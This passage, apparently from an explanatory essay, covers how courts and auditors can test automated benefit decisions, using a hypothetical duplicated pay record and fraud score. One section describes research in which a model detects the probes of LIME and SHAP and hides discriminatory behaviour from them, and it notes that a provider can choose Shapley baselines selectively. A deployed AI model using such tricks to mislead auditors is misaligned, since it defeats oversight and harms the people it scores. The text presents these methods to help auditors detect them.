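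As well as the technical and plain letters, the test should include a friendly one that explains nothing, such as "We value your trust and considered your case carefully under our fair and thorough process." If readers are more satisfied with the plain letter than with the technical one, but no more satisfied than with the empty one, the plain letter's friendly tone may account for the whole improvement.

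The main result would be the share of people who dispute the income when it is wrong, minus the share who dispute it when it is right. If 80% dispute a wrong income and 15% dispute a right one, the letter scores 65 points. A letter scores zero if everybody disputes the income or if nobody does. About 170 people per group would give the agency a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 65%. Three letters and two files make six groups, so it would need roughly 1,000 people.

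Participants should also explain the decision back in their own words, because Rozenblit and Keil's experiment suggests that ticking a box to say they understand it is weak evidence that they do. The agency could ask them what figure it used, where that figure came from and what they would do next. Wrong answers would show which sentence to rewrite, such as the one about addresses if several people think they lost the money because they moved house.

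A trial with invented files can't show what worried people do with a real letter. After introducing the plain letter, the agency should track how many claimants object, how many succeed and how long they wait for their money. It should also check a random sample of undisputed decisions, because otherwise a letter that discourages people from objecting would look like a success.

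## Making an explanation strong enough for a court

Suppose the claimant sends in a payslip for 1,400 and the agency does not believe it. The agency decides that the claimant had a second job and prosecutes them for hiding it, relying mainly on the recorded income of 2,800. Its explanation of that figure now has to persuade a judge, and the claimant's lawyer has good reason to look for faults in it.

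### What the court has to establish

The court must be able to establish that the record is intact, that the system was working, that the explanation matches what the system did, and that the other side can test all of this. Meeting one of these conditions is little evidence that the others are met. For example, an intact log can still contain a false income figure. If only the agency can inspect the program, the court has to rely on the agency's account of how it works.

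"Working" is hard to define. The payment program did what its programmers wrote, so an official could honestly testify that the computer was operating properly in March. A court therefore needs to ask whether the program gives accurate figures for the purpose at hand, which here is counting the pay a person received.

### From section 69 to a presumption

English criminal law has tried two opposite starting points for computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden on whoever wanted to use a computer-produced document as evidence. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not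 affected the document.

The test was easier to meet than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. The witness had to know what the computer was supposed to do but did not have to be an expert. An official at the benefits agency could easily have given such evidence about the March run.

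In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It argued that the section did not address incorrect data, a major source of errors, and that as systems grew more complex, it became harder for any witness to vouch for them. The Commission also drew on the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from the data people enter.

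Since 2000, courts have instead assumed that a computer worked correctly unless someone shows otherwise, a rule called the *presumption of reliability*. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that the software worked.

The best argument for the presumption is the amount of computer evidence that courts handle. The Ministry of Justice notes that a revived section 69 could cover everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages, and that some offences, such as driving offences, lead to many prosecutions. Requiring a witness to vouch for every device would slow down many trials in which nobody doubts the computer.

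But errors are harder to notice than the presumption implies. At Dalmellington, a Horizon bug looked exactly like a sub-postmaster entering the cash twice. Solicitors Journal argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were incorrect. It also points to a bug in the court service's own software that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

Defendants also struggle to rebut the presumption, because they are unlikely to get the evidence they need without access to the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out. They may have to show a fault before anyone gives them the records they need to show it.

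The plain letter would get the claimant out of this circle by showing the repeated record number, which the claimant can compare with a single payslip. The agency would then have to prove that its figure was right. A claimant with only the technical letter could do little more than deny having a second job. Explaining a decision well at the start can therefore affect who has to prove what at trial.

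### The government's review

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between 21 January and 15 April 2025. It proposed to reform the rules only for evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs and automated fraud detection. It proposed to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, and gave text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from phones as examples.

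The agency's income total and fraud score would fall within the reform. The pay records are harder to classify, because they look like captured data, yet the trouble in March began when one of them arrived twice. Software also turns a sensor's signal into a reading in breathalysers, so excluding breathalysers seems more like a practical choice than a consequence of the definition.

Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for AI systems that work with probabilities. In the fraud score example, some of the people the model flags are honest even when it works exactly as intended, so evidence that the computer was working would not help the court decide whether this claimant was one of them.

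On 9 September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Members of the House of Lords had pressed the government to act in February. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the amendment but asked the government to offer something at the bill's next stage. The legal reform charity JUSTICE argued in its parliamentary briefing on the amendment, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), that admissibility requirements would guard against further miscarriages of justice.

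By the next debate, on 10 March, the government planned to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run. Parallel Parliament's record of the debate includes a complaint that this would leave the presumption in place and a question about whether civil cases would get similar treatment. Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has also said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", but that is not yet a new rule.

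*Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), by the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues, proposes a sensible course between the two starting points. Anyone relying on computer evidence would first disclose the system's known faults and how they manage errors and changes. They would have to prove the system reliable only if the disclosure raised doubts. A well-run organisation should already have these documents, so the extra cost in routine cases would be small. In the Horizon cases, this would have put Fujitsu's log of known errors before the court at the start.

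### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. A party can try to avoid this test by presenting a program's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

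Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same requirements to the output itself. The committee published a draft in August 2025. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already receiving AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Many objected to the draft's term "machine-generated". According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice warned that the term could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants.

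In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it for further study. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence". It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also require reasonable notice to the other side.

Even after the redraft, expert panellists at a meeting on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, as Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). The committee could still revive Rule 707, but in May Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was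 more than three years from taking effect.

Rule 707 would in any case do little about the duplicate pay record. The rule might well cover a fraud score, because a score resembles an expert's opinion. But adding two pay records together is ordinary bookkeeping, and a court would probably not treat it as expert testimony even if a person presented it.

Ontario may move sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent proposals to the province's attorney general that would require parties to disclose the AI system, training methods and prompts behind their evidence, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

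### When a company must disclose or lose

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to reversing the English presumption, but only for certain kinds of harm. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product.

If an insulin pump's software gives a patient too large a dose, the patient still has to prove that the pump was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But under Article 9, once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It may also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so a million lines of raw log may not be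 enough.

Article 10 then sets out when the court must presume part of the patient's case:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The pump was defective |
| The pump broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The pump was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The pump was defective |
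| The pump was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for learned models. As an example of excessive difficulty, the directive's introduction describes a claim that would require the patient to explain how an AI system works internally. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and it is the party with the data to do so.

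If the Post Office had faced such a rule, withholding the log of known errors would have counted against it. But the directive would not have helped most sub-postmasters, and it does not help the benefits claimant, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses such as a lost payment. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, with similar rules for claims based on fault, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

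### A tax authority that could not explain its own system

Even an organisation that is the victim may need to explain its software. Between 2012 and 2015, Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, paid out about £1.4 billion on 4,170 claims for dividend tax refunds. The traders behind the claims bought and sold shares around dividend dates, which obscured who owned the shares and allowed more than one party to reclaim tax that had been paid only once. SKAT sued in London for fraud and lost, as Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) explains.

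To win, SKAT had to show that it had relied on false statements in the claims. The employee who processed the claims did not have to analyse those statements, so the court found that no person had relied on them, leaving only the possibility that the software had.

English law accepts that an automated system can rely on a statement if its designers built it on the basis that whoever entered the information was telling the truth. SKAT produced no evidence that anyone had designed its system this way. The system paid whenever somebody submitted a completed form, and the court called SKAT's controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". It held that those controls had caused the payments and that the traders had exploited the system without deceiving it.

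The Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027 and may take a different view. For now, the ruling gives public bodies a strong financial reason to record the purpose of each step in their software. If a fraudster sent the benefits agency a fake pay record, the agency would want a design document, written before the fraud, stating that the program uses pay records to establish, under section 4, the income a person received, and that it pays on the basis that the records are true. Without that document, the agency could prove what its program did with the record and still fail to prove that the lie had mattered.

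### Explanations from someone with a stake in the outcome

An opponent in court has a motive to choose a convenient explanation, and feature attribution offers plenty of choice. Suppose the agency wants to draw attention away from its double counting. Because Shapley values depend on the baseline, it could pick whichever of these suits it best:

| Baseline | Credited to income | Credited to moves |
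|---|---|---|
| Steady income, no moves | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| The claimant in February | 0.61 | 0 |
| Doubled income, no moves | 0 | 0.46 |

With the last one, the agency could truthfully tell the court that, compared with other people whose income had doubled, the claimant's score was high entirely because of the moves, and this explanation would leave out the effect of the wrong income.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argue that this problem arises wherever the two sides have opposing interests. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings and often the model, and an opponent usually has no single correct explanation to check the result against. An opponent with full access to the model and data could examine the model directly and would hardly need the provider's explanation.

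A dishonest provider can build a model that fools an honest explanation tool, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP test altered versions of a case, many of which look unlike any real person. They might test a claimant with 1.4 changes of address. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these artificial cases. Their program sent real people's cases to a model that discriminated by race or sex, and sent the artificial ones to a harmless model.

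The program therefore discriminated in practice, but the tools were mostly examining the harmless model and often ranked an irrelevant input as the most important. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The experiments show that such deception is possible, without showing that companies practise it. A court still cannot assume that a party that could lose the case is acting in good faith.

### Letting the other side run the program

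The most direct remedy is to give an independent expert the program and the saved inputs. The expert can repeat the calculation for the March payment, then remove the second copy of P-881 and see the payment return to 480. The expert can also test any other baseline, so the claimant's lawyer no longer has to trust the agency's choice.

The agency might hand over a cleaner program than the one it used. If its log from March includes the program's fingerprint, and somebody outside the agency holds a copy, the expert can detect the switch. Otherwise, the expert can rerun a random sample of old decisions. Suppose the substitute gives a different answer in 1% of cases. The chance that 300 randomly chosen cases would all match is

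0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 300 matches are good evidence that the two programs differ in fewer than 1% of decisions. They don't prove that the programs agree on any particular decision, and the expert should always rerun the disputed case as well.

Using real cases also defeats the trick Slack and colleagues described, because their program classifies real people's data as real. When the expert then tests altered cases, the changes should be realistic, such as one move instead of two. An expert who can read the code should also look for any code that sorts cases before scoring them.

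Makers of AI forensic tools are reluctant to disclose their methods, though a serious hearing on reliability would probably require it, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). A court can restrict disclosure to named experts under a confidentiality order. If the supplier still refuses, the reasoning in the Houston teachers' case implies that the organisation can keep the method secret but should stop using it against people.

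Even the search for relevant documents may now depend on software that nobody in court can examine. Prosecutors must hand over material that could help the defence, and they increasingly want AI to find it among millions of files. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that information about how these tools rank documents may be unavailable to the prosecutors using them. A tool searching for words such as "fraud" may miss an innocuous email that would clear a defendant. In the benefits case, the defence should ask for specific items, such as every pay record numbered P-881, so that it relies less on the search.

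Experts cost far more than the 480 at stake, so hiring one would not make sense for a claimant appealing over the payment alone. The tribunal could instead order the agency to rerun the March calculation with one pay record while the claimant watches. A criminal trial justifies an independent expert, and the state may have to pay for one if the defendant cannot.

### Explanations with a logical guarantee

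Because LIME tests only a sample of cases, there may be exceptions it never encountered. Logic-based methods can rule exceptions out. They look for a set of inputs that is sufficient to guarantee the decision, whatever the values of all the other inputs. For a case *x*, a set of inputs *S* is sufficient if

decision(*x′*) = decision(*x*) for every *x′* that agrees with *x* on *S*

An *abductive explanation* is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, and removing any of them would lose that guarantee. To find one, a program fixes all the inputs at their actual values, then tries freeing them one at a time. Each time, a solver, which is a program that searches for contradictions in logical formulas, checks whether any values of the freed inputs would change the decision. If it proves that none would, the newly freed input stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again, and the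 inputs still fixed at the end form the explanation.

Here is the test for the March hold, which needs a score above 0.6:

| Input set free | A value that releases the payment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March income | 1,400 | 0.12 |
| February income | 2,800 | 0.12 |
| Recent moves | 0 | 0.27 |

Letting any of the three vary can change the result, so the explanation must include all of them. If the model also took the claimant's current address as an input but gave it no weight, the solver would prove that the address made no difference and leave it out of the explanation. An official who then blamed the hold on the address would be contradicting the proof.

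Guarantees like this expose weaknesses in other methods. In *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020), Alexey Ignatiev reported checking the explanations that LIME, SHAP and Anchors gave for tree-based models. On the COMPAS data, most of the explanations from each method were not sufficient to guarantee the prediction. LIME and SHAP do not promise sufficiency, so the check partly tested them on something they were not built to do. The result is still a good reason for a court not to assume that the main factors listed in an explanation were enough to settle the decision.

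The proofs are quick for simple formulas and single decision trees but require a great deal of computation for large neural networks. An explanation of a complicated model may also have to list dozens of inputs to guarantee the result. Because the guarantee covers every possible value, the explanation may include inputs that matter only for combinations no real person has. The benefits agency's model is small enough to avoid most of these difficulties, which is another advantage of a readable model.

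### Proving which model ran without revealing it

Sometimes a supplier has a good reason to keep its model secret, but thousands of people need assurance that it applied the same rule to all of them. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a cryptographic solution in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argue that publishing the source code is neither necessary nor enough to show that an organisation ran the announced program properly. One of their examples is an American visa lottery whose results the government had to cancel after a programming error caused about 90% of the winners to be drawn from people who applied in the first two days.

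Under this approach, the organisation publishes a *commitment* to its rule before it decides any cases. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment reveals nothing about the rule but prevents the organisation from changing it later. For each decision, the organisation then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed rule produced this result from this person's data, without revealing the rule.

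Many of these proofs turn the steps of a calculation into polynomials, expressions such as *x*² + 3*x* + 2. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the organisation has cheated, its polynomial will differ from the correct one, and a check at a random point will almost certainly reveal this. With a degree of one million and 10³⁸ possible points, the chance of missing the error is at most

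10⁶ ÷ 10³⁸ = 10⁻³²

Other steps hide the secret values while allowing this check. Producing the proof takes much more computing than running the model, but checking it can take very little.

In *ExpProof* (2025), Chhavi Yadav and colleagues applied the idea to explanations. Their system proves that a committed model made a prediction and that the provider correctly ran a version of LIME on it, using random samples the provider could not choose to its own advantage. For small neural networks, making a proof took up to about a minute and a half, and checking it took a fraction of a second. At 90 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 held payments would take one machine 250 hours, so an agency could reasonably produce them only for disputed cases.

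Language models need much more work. In *zkGPT* (2025), Wenjie Qu and colleagues report proving a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. An earlier system, *zkLLM* (2024), took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Leading models in 2026 are far larger than either. Both systems proved only the model's output, not an explanation of it.

The proofs also leave important gaps. *ExpProof* would stop a provider from altering LIME's output, but if the committed model contained a detector like the one Slack and colleagues built, LIME's explanation could be misleading and the provider could still give a valid proof that LIME had produced it. Proof systems usually replace a model's arithmetic with whole-number approximations, so someone must also check that the approximate model gives the same decision near the cut-off. The proofs don't check the input data either,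 so the benefits agency could prove that its model scored the claimant at 0.73 on an income of 2,800 even though the claimant never earned that amount.

For the agency, giving the model to an expert under a confidentiality order would be cheaper and more informative. Cryptographic proofs make more sense when a supplier must satisfy many people who would never agree on one expert, or when a court wants assurance about every decision in a large programme.

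### The checks for the March payment

Suppose the agency kept the record it should have kept, and the payroll company's own list shows that it sent P-881 once. The court could then work through the evidence like this:

| What the court asks | Evidence it needs | Result for March |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the log? | The fingerprint that an outside auditor received that night | It matches, so the log is intact |
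| Does the log match events outside the agency? | The payroll company's list and the claimant's payslip | There was one payment of 1,400, so the second record is a copy |
| Was the payment program fit for its purpose? | Known faults, recent changes and a test with a repeated record | It counts repeated records as extra income |
| Is the explanation faithful? | A rerun with one copy of P-881 | The payment is 480 and the fraud score is 0.12 |
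| Did the agency use the fraud model it disclosed? | The model's fingerprint from March and a rerun of the original data | The fingerprint matches and the score is 0.73 |
| Were there lawful grounds for the hold? | Reasons that an official recorded before the payment stopped | There is only the score, which depended on the wrong income |
| Could the claimant's side test all this? | Both records, the formula and supervised access to the model | Its expert gets the same results |

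The prosecution should fail on this evidence. The agency's log is genuine and its explanation is accurate, and together they show that the claimant did not earn 2,800.

If the agency had prosecuted the claimant with two jobs, the same checks would have supported its income figure, because two payslips would match two pay records with different numbers. The claimant would still have a good defence if they had reported both jobs, because a correct income figure is not evidence that they hid any income.
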